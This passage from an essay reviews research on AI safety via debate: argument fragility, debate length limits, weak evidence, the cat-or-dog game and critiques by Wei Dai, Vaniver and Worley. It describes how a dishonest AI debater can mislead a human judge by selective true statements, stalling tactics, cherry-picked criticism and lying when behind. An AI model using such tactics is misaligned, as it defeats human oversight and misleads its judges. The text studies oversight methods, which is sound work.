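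If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead win by showing that the argument depends on every one of those papers.

Li and colleagues measure this kind of fragility with ρ (rho), a number borrowed from complexity theory. In simple terms, if Bob chooses subclaims as well as possible, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. With 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4, and with 50 papers it is 50. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, which matches Bob's 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly.

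The rules set an upper limit on ρ, and the debate can then go through several levels. Suppose that each claim rests on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three levels. The full argument ends in 970,299 separate points. Bob's chance of reaching a false one in a single debate is at least 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4), so about 300 debates would give him a 99% chance. The judge decides only one point in each debate, which makes about 300 points instead of 970,299. This saving grows with every level, but so does the number of debates that Bob needs. With ten levels, he might succeed only once in about a million debates.

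Under these rules, an honest debater has one strategy that works against any opponent. If a claim is true and has a suitable argument, Alice wins by presenting that argument honestly. If the claim is false, Bob wins with overwhelming probability by repeating the procedure enough times. This holds for each question, not only on average.

Bob's new option also gives the judge a way to handle one kind of ignorance. In 2018 a debater could say that nobody could settle a question, and the judge had to decide whether this was an excuse. Now Bob can say that nobody could reliably check Alice's argument, but he has to prove it by showing that ρ is too high. He can't use this objection against every argument, so it doesn't make debate useless, whereas an unlimited right to plead ignorance would.

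Honest debaters with fragile arguments are at a disadvantage. If Alice has a correct argument in which 100 steps must all be true, Bob can get it rejected without finding a flaw. Li and colleagues regard this as a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on uncertain human judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong. The restriction is reasonable for social science, where independent studies can support the same conclusion. It is a more serious problem in engineering, where a design may be safe only if every part works. Alice could instead use a less fragile argument for the same conclusion, but she may not have one.

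There is some practical evidence that AI systems can learn to find errors in long arguments. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 project that trained models for mathematical reasoning on a large scale, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising that criticism. This is encouraging for debates in which somebody can find the mistake, but it isn't evidence of how debaters would behave when nobody can.

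Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that debaters can ask what a person would decide about a question but can't rely on any pattern in the answers. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption. Under it, the number of judgements needed to find a false subclaim grows at least as fast as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of fragile arguments. Researchers would have to find some regularity in how people judge, such as a reliable link between their answers to related questions, and show that debaters can use it.

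## Does every true answer have a short convincing argument?

A debater who knows the right answer still has to defend it in a limited number of turns. Some true answers may need more explanation than a judge has time to hear, and a length limit would then favour whichever answer is easier to defend. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei argued that short debates can still settle very complicated questions, because a debate doesn't have to cover everything that bears on the answer.

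### One path through a tree of arguments

"AI safety via debate" describes the possible debates about a question as a tree, in which every statement branches into the replies an opponent could make. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree. If every statement allows ten sensible replies, a debate of six statements has a million possible paths, and no judge could read them all. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, follow only one. If each of them makes the strongest available statement at every turn, that path is evidence about the paths they didn't take. Similarly, the best first move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players gives some indication of which moves were good.

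Irving and his co-authors claimed that arguments are usually long because they branch into many subarguments, most of which a debate can skip. Other arguments look long because every step depends on the one before, but the debaters can shorten these too by repeatedly halving the part in dispute.

### Tracing a false count of primes

The debate about counting primes shows how much work this can save the judge. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She must also say how many are below 512, and she correctly says 97. This commits her to 76 primes between 512 and 1,023, but there are 75, so Bob says her count for the upper half is wrong. Alice divides that range in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

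| Halvings so far | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Alice loses. Different counts along the way would only have changed which number she had to falsely call prime. If she had said 172 and answered honestly after that, every count Bob could have challenged would have been true.

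The judge did ten subtractions and tested one number instead of 1,024. Each further halving doubles the range a debate can cover, so 30 halvings are enough for a billion numbers. The method works because the counts for the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, Bob can always point to a half whose count is wrong.

### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Counting primes belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can solve according to the 2018 theorem. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube. A computer can count primes with this little memory because it can test the numbers one by one, remembering only the current number and the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE. So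 is simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps, provided that a description of the process at any one moment is short.

The proof builds debate up one statement at a time. If only Alice speaks, she wins when there is some statement that the judge accepts. This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only when there is some statement that the judge accepts for every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "for every" and takes debate up one level in complexity theory's polynomial hierarchy. Debate reaches PSPACE only if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, because a fixed number of turns keeps it at a fixed level.

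So the theorem guarantees an argument that is short only in the sense that its length is a polynomial in the length of the question. Such an argument can still be far too long. If the number of statements needed were the square of the question's length in words, a debate about a 1,000-word question would have a million statements.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, but real ones have to learn to find the winning arguments. Buhl and colleagues therefore include "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needs, meaning assurance that training tries enough strategies to discover the good ones. The theorem also assumes that the designers may choose a different judge for every problem. For the primes, they can write a small program that subtracts and tests one number. But nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a novel is good, and designers can't replace a human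 judge with one suited to each question.

### Wei Dai's objection about length

In the LessWrong thread on *AI safety via debate*, Wei Dai warned that debating an answer as long as a novel could take an impractical number of rounds because each statement must be short. He added that the question itself could also be enormous, as in a request to help a user "given everything known about them".

The paper has a partial remedy for questions and answers that are too long to show to a judge, such as a question about the whole internet or a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. The debaters can reveal small parts of the question or of either answer. The system has to guarantee that these parts are genuine, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Bob can then win by showing the judge one false sentence on page 63 of the summary,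 and the judge doesn't have to read the other 99 pages.

Quoting works well for faults confined to one place, but Wei Dai's second point concerns qualities that are spread throughout an answer. Suppose the question asks for a piece of software, and the rules allow only a few short statements to keep debates practical. To show that a program is good, a debater may need to explain its architecture, including how its parts fit together and how easily programmers can change them later. If there's no room for this, the debaters will concentrate on qualities that are easier to argue for, such as size and speed. The judge then gets a fast program instead of the well-designed one they probably wanted.

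The damage would also affect answers that users take from a trained system without hearing a debate, because a system that learned to write programs suited to short debates would keep writing them that way.

A capable Alice might get round the limit by finding a consequence of good design that she can state briefly. She could say that adding a new currency means editing one file in her program and 40 in Bob's, and the judge could check both figures. But programmers value many things about a well-organised program that nobody can reduce to one figure, and training would still favour the measurable qualities.

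Irving agreed that debate would favour answers that short debates can settle. He suggested that this could also be called a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of", and thought it too early to say which description was more accurate. He considered the important question to be whether the limit would lead to misleading answers or only to less precise ones, including "I don't know". In the software example, it would be imprecise to answer that nobody can rank the two programs in the time available, but misleading to answer that Bob's program is better because it runs faster.

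### When a short debate misleads

The model that Kovařík and Carey published in 2019 shows that both outcomes are possible and makes it easier to see what separates them. It generalises the digit experiment, in which players revealed pixels. The world is a list of features, each of which is a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debate then has five steps:

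1. Both debaters see the whole list, and the judge sees none of it.
2. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that a statement is true.
3. They take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*.
4. The judge calculates the expected answer from the revealed features.
5. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's, and gains points for the opponent's distance.

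The first debater scores |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, where *b* is the judge's final belief and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two answers. The second debater scores the negative of this.

The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one and punish a false report. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and does the arithmetic perfectly, but has the patience to hear only 2*N* features. The judge also treats these features as if they had turned up by chance, and draws no conclusion from what the debaters chose to reveal or leave out.

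Kovařík and Carey proved that such debates always lead to the truth if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because the debater with the true answer can reveal everything relevant without help. But if the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

In one example of the kind they call unfair, a machine is safe only if all 20 of its parts work, and all 20 do. Before the debate, the judge thinks each part is as likely to work as not. Each debater has ten turns. Alice says the machine is safe and reveals ten working parts. Bob says it isn't. He has no broken part to reveal, so he reports the colour of the paint and nine other irrelevant facts. The judge reasons that the ten remaining parts all work with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and concludes that the machine is almost certainly unsafe.

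Bob wins without saying anything false. Training would make this worse, since a well-trained Alice would foresee this loss and also say that the machine is almost certainly unsafe, so the judge would hear both debaters give the same wrong answer.

With 11 parts instead of 20, this judge would end up at 50%, because only one part would remain in doubt. Kovařík and Carey used a stricter test to produce the largest possible error from one missing feature. In their test, every feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes only if each relevant feature equals exactly 1. If nobody has revealed a feature's value, the judge gives practically no chance that it is exactly 1.

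In another example, a light has 101 switches and is on only if an odd number of them are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's belief that the light is on stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every switch, which they can't do in 20 turns. Under optimal play, both debaters answer "50%". Kovařík and Carey count this as an error of one half, because the light is either on or off. By Irving's standard it is the harmless outcome, since "50%" is an honest way of saying "I don't know".

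The machine and the light cases have the same limit on turns, but they differ in what the judge assumes about the facts that nobody has had time to present. If the judge assumes those facts could equally well support either side, the judge stays undecided. If the judge's assumptions favour one side, that side wins by default, whether or not it is right. In the software case, a judge who assumes that two programs are about equally well designed until somebody proves otherwise will choose the faster one and won't notice that anything is missing.

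Debaters also need an incentive to admit ignorance. Suppose developers treat a debate that confuses the judge as inconclusive and count it as a loss for both sides. Kovařík argued in a later post, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, that this would discourage a debater from pointing out a flaw in the opponent's case when doing so would confuse the judge. If a confused judge meant a draw, the debater would still point out the flaw to avoid losing. So a debate that runs out of time should end in a draw, with neither side better or worse off than average.

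### Signs that a debate was too short

*AI safety via debate* recommends that developers test a debate by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working.

The light example shows why this test is useful. Suppose that each of the 101 switches has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on, but all of them happen to be on. After Alice reveals one switch, the judge is 91% sure that the light is on, because the judge expects the rest to be off. Bob reveals another and the judge's confidence falls to 9%, then Alice reveals a third and it returns to 91%. Whoever speaks last wins, even though the judge is nearly certain after every turn.

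Kovařík and Carey suggested a related check, reversing the order of speaking to see how much the result changes. In their model, the worst error is at least half the gap between the two results. For this light, the gap is more than 80 points, so the debate could be wrong by more than 40 points.

Neither check would catch the mistake about the machine, because the judge's probability that it is safe rises from about one in a million to 1 in 1,024 without ever swinging, and the order of speaking makes no difference. A large swing is therefore good evidence that a debate has failed, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

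A dishonest debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Suppose Bob reveals that the manufacturer recalled one batch of steel. The judge loses confidence in Alice's bridge, and she has to spend a turn revealing that engineers retested that batch and found it sound. In a harsher version, Alice needs several facts to explain away one problem. If each of Bob's points takes her three replies to answer, four points require 12 replies, but she has only 10 turns.

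The judge might hold a separate debate about whether Bob is stalling, but Kovařík and Carey noted that this could be harder to judge than the original question. They also mentioned Stuart Armstrong's idea, from an earlier post, of testing people's understanding with an exam. A judge who scores no better after a debate than before it has probably been listening to distractions.

### When a short debate is enough

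Kovařík and Carey also found conditions under which debates come close to the truth long before the debaters have said everything. In one version of the model, each statement reveals a single binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If *L* measures how much the answer can vary in total, the error after *N* turns each is at most *L*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. When *L* is 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine turns each and 1/32 after 25. The general result doesn't depend much on the particular weights. A short debate is reliable here because the debaters can settle the features that affect the answer most first, and nothing they leave out can change the answer by much.

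They proved something similar for questions where each fact is a separate piece of evidence and the judge can add the pieces together. If both debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose Alice is ahead by 3 units of evidence after four turns each, and Bob's latest fact was worth 0.4. His six remaining facts can add at most 2.4, so he can't catch up.

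These results give Irving's reply some support. For a question of this sort, a limit on length makes the answer a little less precise but not wrong. Kovařík and Carey left open which real questions are like this and which are like the machine.

Their negative results also depend on the model's rule that debaters can only reveal individual features, a restriction the 2018 proposal doesn't have. In a debate in words, Alice can claim that all 20 parts work and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't. He can't, so she wins in a single step. Words also shorten the debate about the light. Alice states whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, first for all 101 and then for each half. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process until, after seven halvings, they reach a single switch. The same method reduced 1,024 numbers to one in ten steps, while a debate that could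 only reveal one number at a time might have needed to reveal all 1,024.

Kovařík and Carey themselves thought such high-level claims were critical to debate's success. In their example, one debater says a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it's a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to others, and the exchange ends when one debater contradicts an earlier claim or says something specific enough to check.

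Their examples therefore show that short debates rely on claims about the whole that can be broken down into claims about the parts, not that debate fails whenever an answer depends on more facts than there are turns. The length objection is strongest when claims can't be broken down this way.

### Simulations with random events

Halving can check both counts and long simulations, but *AI safety via debate* points out that it works for a simulation only if each step has exactly one correct outcome. If some steps are random, Alice can choose their outcomes herself, as she did with the 100 coin tosses that all came up heads.

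Alice's choices can be much harder to notice than that. Suppose a simulated river rises or falls by one centimetre every hour, with equal probability, and she wants to show that it will flood. Over 1,000 hours she reports 560 rises and 440 falls, which leaves the river 120 centimetres higher. Any single hour looks normal, but a fair simulation would produce at least 560 rises in only about one in 12,000 runs.

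Irving and his co-authors considered three replies:

- The question could specify the random numbers in advance. There would then be one correct result, and the theorem would apply. But the debaters would have to know exactly what follows from those numbers, and the authors doubted that a real system could learn this, especially when small changes have large effects.
- Bob could point to some overall measure that behaves suspiciously. Here he could simply count the rises. The authors did not believe that every misleading simulation contains such a sign.
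- Bob could present a simulation of his own that is just as plausible and in which the river doesn't flood. This suggests that single simulations can't settle the question. Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice whose simulation was typical.

The doubly-efficient rules of 2023 later solved the problem for some tasks.

Even simple statistics make debates longer. To check the average income of a million people, the debaters would split them in half about 20 times, stating the average for each group. They would also need to describe each group in terms the judge understands and calculate its average. This is possible, but a question about economic policy may depend on dozens of such averages.

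### Concepts that nobody can formalise

Alice can split a count in half because addition is a rule that connects the parts to the total. People have no such rule for many of the qualities they care about. A novel can have a good first half and a good second half and still fail because the halves don't belong together. If Alice says the novel works as a whole and Bob says it doesn't, he may not be able to point to a single chapter that shows the problem.

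The judge in the functor example could at least check the argument's form, but a claim that a novel works as a whole has no form that anyone can check.

A later post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, says directly that a debater must be able to break a concept into parts that the judge can verify in a reasonable time. Its example is explaining something that depends on computers and the internet to a person living in 1800, who would first have to be convinced that electricity exists. An update to the post concedes that this person wouldn't need to understand electricity fully to check the answer. A debater can therefore skip most of the explanation and look for the one disputed point that the judge can test. This doesn't help if the dispute is about how well the whole thing works and no single point would decide it.

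### Debates without a fixed end

Philosophy may be a harder case still. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, posted on February 10, 2019, Wei Dai described philosophy as an endless debate in which people keep proposing ideas, arguments, counterarguments and replies to those. He contrasted it with mathematics, where a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. This makes mathematics comparable to NP. He thought there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every problem in philosophy.

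PSPACE doesn't cover this possibility. A debate in the 2018 theorem may be very long, but the length of the question limits it. Wei Dai's comparison was with a kind of imaginary computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again. An observer can't tell whether the printed answer will change again, just as people who have reached a philosophical conclusion don't know whether the next argument will overturn it.

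One reader of the post attributed the difference to the kind of steps each subject uses. Mathematicians agree on a small set of basic steps, each quick to check. Philosophers have no agreed set, so anyone can object to any step, and someone else can object to the objection. The reader added that questions leave philosophy when people find a trusted way to check the arguments, as they did when they began repeating scientific experiments. Some debates that have no fixed end today might therefore get one later. Another reader doubted that philosophers are much worse than physicists at finding correct answers, and thought physicists are mainly better at reaching a temporary consensus.

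Part of Wei Dai's post applies to debate as a training method, though that wasn't his main subject. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to arguments already heard. He wrote that it is tempting to train a model only to evaluate arguments and then search for those it rates best. The 2018 plan is close to this because a model predicts human verdicts and the debaters search for statements that win those verdicts.

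He thought this had some chance of turning out well, but he saw no way to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would avoid disaster, especially in the long run. A model trained on people's present verdicts learns their present standards, which philosophical arguments sometimes change. If Alice and Bob debated whether insects matter morally and had to stop after ten statements, the judge might side with whoever spoke last. Asking for the judge's opinion after each statement would reveal this, but even a settled opinion would prove little, because an eleventh statement might change it.

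## Can many weak considerations be judged one at a time?

A short debate follows one line of argument, but some sound conclusions don't rest on any single argument. A doctor may diagnose an illness from a dozen mild symptoms, each of which healthy people sometimes have. A judge who examines any one symptom will find that it doesn't prove the diagnosis.

### Why refuting one point is enough to win

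The 2018 rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent made. According to *AI safety via debate*, short debates are powerful only with this rule. Suppose Alice gives five reasons for her answer, supports each with five more, and supports each of those with another five. If Bob had to answer them all, he would need 155 replies, and Alice could win by giving more reasons than he had time to answer. Under the rule, he answers one reason at each level, so three replies are enough. Shah wrote in his newsletter that he had at first found this focus on a single path quite unintuitive.

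The rule is fair to Alice if she needs every reason she gives. In a proof, for example, one bad step invalidates the whole proof. If she offers two separate proofs and one contains a mistake, she loses even though the other is sound, but she could have presented only the sound one. She can't protect herself this way when her case rests on many weak signs, because she needs most of them.

Suppose a historian asks whether Smith or Jones wrote an unsigned letter, and at first thinks both equally likely. Alice says Smith wrote it. She has found 20 habits of style in the letter, such as writing "upon" instead of "on", and each is 1.2 times as likely to appear if Smith wrote the letter as if Jones did. One such habit raises the probability that Smith wrote it from 50% to only about 55%. But if the habits are independent evidence, the historian can multiply the 20 ratios, which gives odds of about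 38 to 1 in favour of Smith, a probability of more than 97%.

Bob, who says Jones, can pick any of the 20 habits and correctly point out that Jones sometimes writes that way too. A judge who accepts this as a refutation gives Bob the win, although Alice's answer is very probably correct. Even if Bob showed that one habit was no evidence at all, the other 19 would still give odds of 32 to 1 in favor of Alice's answer.

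### Attacking only overconfidence

Irving, Christiano and Amodei saw this problem and proposed that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob could then attack a weak point only if Alice had overstated it. If she says that "upon" makes Smith 1.2 times as likely, Bob has to show that the right figure is lower. Pointing out that Jones also used the word isn't enough, because her figure already accounts for that.

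Alice also has to say how strong her signs are together. *AI safety via debate* suggests that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they reach a single consideration. Alice might claim odds of 38 to 1 overall, and about 6 to 1 for each half of her list. Bob disputes one half, and after a few more splits they are arguing about one habit. The three researchers thought this would work perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations. Multiplying odds is about as simple. The researchers did not know whether the method gives the right answer in general.

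Judging the signs one at a time can fail when they are related. Suppose a copyist rewrote the letter and introduced ten of the 20 habits. Those ten aren't evidence of who wrote it, so the true odds are only about 6 to 1. Alice may still have measured correctly how often each habit appears in the two men's other letters. Bob therefore has to dispute her claim that the habits are independent. That claim concerns the whole list, so the judge can't check it by looking at one habit.

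Small errors also matter because they multiply. If each habit really makes Smith only 1.1 times as likely, the odds are about 7 to 1 instead of 38 to 1. Repeated halving in the debate about counting primes ended with a number that either was or wasn't prime, but here it ends with a dispute about whether one habit should leave the historian 54.5% or 52.4% sure that Smith wrote the letter. Few people could judge a difference that small.

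*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) said that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments could give confidence in debates that rely on them. It added that a judge may need to understand how probabilities combine before any debater can put weak evidence together properly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell asked whether debates about probability would make it too easy to lie with statistics.

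Irving and Askell considered a test that uses gambles, such as a choice between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 40% of the time and $3 otherwise. Psychologists have documented many biases in such choices. But an honest debater can show in one line that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, so a liar would struggle to compete. Irving and Askell also mentioned that people may reason better about frequencies. Alice could say that Smith wrote 55 out of every 100 letters with this habit. The judge would probably find this easier to understand, but would still have to distinguish 55 letters from 52.

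### Cherry-picked criticism

In the LessWrong thread on *AI safety via debate*, Wei Dai argued that stating confidence would not protect an honest debater. The right confidence in a point is what the debater, Alice, would reach with unlimited time to think through everything she knows. With limited time, she will often miss it. If she is honest and well calibrated, she will be too confident about as often as she is too doubtful. But her opponent, Bob, can ignore half of her points, spend twice as long as she did on each of the others, and attack the one she overstated most, without doing more thinking in total than she did.

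Suppose Alice gives ten probabilities, and her errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest overstatement among the ten will average about 8 points. If Bob studies only five of the estimates and works out the right figure for each, the largest overstatement he finds will still average about 6 points.

The table shows what happens if the judge rules against Alice whenever Bob can find an overstatement of more than 10 points, assuming that her errors are independent and that Bob can check every estimate.

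| Number of points in Alice's case | Largest overstatement, on average | Chance that one exceeds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 6 points | 11% |
| 10 | 8 points | 21% |
| 20 | 9 points | 37% |

Alice is equally careful in every row, but the more points her answer needs, the more often she loses. Wei Dai concluded that this kind of debate disadvantages answers that need several weak lines of argument. The system would learn in training to avoid such answers, even when they are right.

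A more tolerant judge wouldn't solve the problem, because a dishonest Alice could exaggerate every consideration by the full allowance. In the dispute about the letter, an allowance of 5 percentage points would let her claim that a worthless habit makes Smith 54.5% likely instead of 50%. With 20 worthless habits, she could reach odds of 38 to 1 without any evidence.

Christiano replied that he was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix the problem of cherry-picked criticism. He suggested training models, as in amplification, to predict how a debate about each subquestion would end, and thought this was probably a good idea in practice. In the letter example, a model could predict which figure would survive a debate about each of the 20 habits, and the judge could use all 20 predictions, so the habit Bob liked least would count no more than any other.

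This could help a great deal if the errors are independent. The average of the ten estimates described above is typically off by about 1.6 points, compared with 8 for the largest overstatement. But independence is a strong assumption. If judges tend to overrate evidence from style, a model that predicts their verdicts will overrate all 20 habits, and averaging won't remove the error. Christiano didn't work out the mechanism in the thread.

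Wei Dai also considered whether Alice could defend herself by showing that she had done as well as possible in the time she had. She might say, for instance, that an error of 8 points is normal for the worst of ten quick estimates. To accept this, the judge needs a standard of good reasoning under limited resources, which philosophers and economists call a theory of bounded rationality. The judge would have to know whether Alice should have studied all ten points briefly or only the two most important ones in depth. If the judge has no such standard, Alice must teach one and then show that she followed it. Wei Dai pointed out that amplification faces a similar problem, because it needs a basic set of sound reasoning methods.

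*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reverses the roles in the 2018 remedy. Bob states the probabilities, so Alice can now look for the worst estimate and challenge it.

Weak evidence remains difficult under these rules. According to the 2025 paper, Bob can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. He could rate each of Alice's 20 habits at 1.1 instead of 1.2, and she would have to win a dispute over two percentage points. The paper's requirement that small changes in probability must not alter the conclusion protects honest arguments from this. If an argument fails the requirement, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, but an honest Alice may be unable to establish a true one. Failing to establish a true claim is much less dangerous than accepting a false one.

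### The cat-or-dog game

In 2018 people could try out some of these problems in the game on OpenAI's website. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything and draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one pixel, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be certain is genuine.

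The blog post *AI safety via debate* gives an example about a photograph. Alice truthfully says the photograph shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one pixel for which Bob has no plausible explanation, and Alice reveals that pixel.

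The paper argued that limiting Alice and Bob to revealing one pixel each was not a serious restriction. Alice can state the colour of as many pixels as she likes. If one of these statements is false, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he reveals none, he in effect admits that she is right.

When OpenAI staff played the game informally, the honest player usually won, even though the staff typically limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. These results are encouraging, but nobody measured a success rate. The game also suits the one-refutation rule, because one exposed pixel can show that a player is lying about the whole picture.

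### Five arguments against one pixel

Vaniver, who played several rounds in May 2018, found that one pixel can't settle disputes about many of an animal's features. Whiskers are fairly strong evidence of a cat, but a light pixel could be a whisker or a reflection on the fur. He found the pixel reliably useful only for judging the shape of the pupils. If one player draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, some pixel must be dark according to one and light according to the other.

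He worried that a liar could make five arguments for a dog when the honest player could disprove only one. Disproving it would also use up the pixel that the honest player needed to show the shape of the pupils. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each argument doubles the odds of a dog. All five arguments give odds of 32 to 1, and the four left after one is disproved still give 16 to 1.

The one-refutation rule is meant to prevent this, because the judge stops weighing the other four arguments once the honest player has exposed one. The rule is therefore hard to give up, even though it is unfair to an honest debater with 20 weak pieces of evidence. To treat both debaters fairly, the judge has to distinguish a lie from an honest estimate that turned out too high.

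Judging considerations one at a time can be difficult even with pixels, as Vaniver explained when a commenter repeated the paper's argument that one pixel is enough. If a player calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing it proves little. The opponent may also want to save the one pixel they can reveal in case a bigger lie follows. In one game, a player revealed a "pupil" pixel with about a quarter of full brightness. The opponent then revealed a nearly black pixel next to it, which was the real pupil. The first player had told the truth about the pixel's colour and misled the judge only about what it showed.

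The commenter replied that players should give exact colour values and that the judge could rule against anyone who offered impressions instead. An honest player could then list many values. Even if the list didn't prove that the opponent was lying, it could make honesty win more often, which should be enough for training to favour it. This is a good answer for photographs, but evidence such as a writer's style has no exact values that both sides can read off.

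Vaniver agreed that honesty would surely win if both players could describe the whole photograph, since the judge would need to check only one pixel from each description. But this assumes that listening takes little effort and checking takes a lot. When people use debate to make real decisions, following the arguments also takes a lot of time.

The commenter was also concerned about cases where neither player is lying. His colleagues had played with a drawing that one of them sincerely took for a cat and the other for a dog. It had large round pupils, which suggested a dog, and a pink triangular nose, which suggested a cat. The players agreed that the drawing had these features but not on which animal they indicated, so no pixel could settle the dispute. He thought debaters should give probabilities in such cases and support them with probabilistic arguments, but complained that the paper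 contained too little about what those debates would look like.

### How much must the judge know?

Vaniver won one game by pointing out that the animal had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs can't have. This was decisive only if the judge believed him. He could have invented a similar fact, and his opponent couldn't have disproved it by revealing a pixel. In another game he was the judge, and both players agreed on a coat colour he knew only dogs have. The player arguing for a cat apparently didn't know this, or he would have disputed the colour.

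These games led him to suspect that judges may need expertise close to the debaters' own, or even greater. He gave the example of a drug that might extend life by clearing out ageing cells or shorten it by suddenly leaving many dead ones. To settle such a dispute, the debaters have to find a small fact they disagree about, and must also agree on what it would imply. If they agree about the facts but dispute every inference, a judge without medical knowledge has nothing to check.

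The commenter accepted that the judge must know enough to assess the disputed inferences. An honest debater could sometimes teach the judge, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a textbook, but the commenter didn't know what to do when this was impossible. The judge could confirm in a textbook that dogs don't have tortoiseshell coats, but would be much less likely to find out there how to weigh a pink nose against round pupils.

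## Does rewarding victory stop debaters from finding better answers?

Gordon Worley objected in a May 2018 LessWrong commentary that debate penalises debaters for switching to a better answer. Suppose Alice has recommended Alaska, Bob has recommended Bali, and Alice realises halfway through the debate that Hawaii is better than either. She can't say so without losing, because the rules treat switching answers as admitting defeat. Bob wins the round, but Worley thought that in an important sense both debaters had lost, since the game stopped Alice from giving the better answer she had found.

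Worley thought debate could choose a winner, but he saw nothing in it that would move the debaters towards better answers. He argued that debaters have to answer before they have heard the arguments against their answers and that, because the reward is zero-sum, neither gains anything by helping the other improve.

Worley also doubted that the game would keep debaters honest. *AI safety via debate* suggests telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered. He noted that this was only a hope, and he saw no compelling argument that judges could reliably punish such statements. People often have an incentive to lie in debates, and he expected AI debaters to have one too.

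A debater who is losing has the most to gain from a lie. Irving and his co-authors compared this debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the player's expected score but gives some chance of winning. They suggested that, instead of just naming a winner, the judge could give one debater, Alice, a score between −1 and 1, and give her opponent, Bob, the negative of it. Suppose honesty would certainly earn Alice −0.2, while a lie has a 30% chance of earning 0.1 and a 70% chance of earning −0.9. If only winning counts, she should lie. If the score counts, she should stay honest, because the lie would earn her −0.6 on average. Worley liked this idea, though it requires the judge to decide how badly a debater lost, which is harder than naming the winner.

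### Worley's alternative

Worley preferred a method that he called dialectical alignment, in which a single agent argues with itself.

1. The agent states a thesis and argues for it, up to a fixed limit.
2. It then argues for the opposite, within the same limit.
3. It looks for a synthesis that all these arguments together support better than they support either side.
4. The synthesis becomes the new thesis, and the process repeats until time runs out.

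The agent might begin with the thesis that the person should go to Alaska, which needs no passport. It then objects that Alaska is cold. A synthesis would be to go somewhere warm in the United States, which leads to the answer Hawaii.

At first, a person would judge how well the arguments supported each position, but Worley intended the agent to take over this job eventually. The person would then have no independent check on the agent. If it left out a serious objection to Hawaii, no opponent would have a reason to raise it.

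Worley had not yet published the method as a worked-out proposal, so he was comparing a sketch to a game with definite rules. He admitted that the agent might never settle on a synthesis and that he had no general solution to this. He also accepted that debate could be useful inside a larger process that changes or replaces the debaters between games.

### Learning from one game to the next

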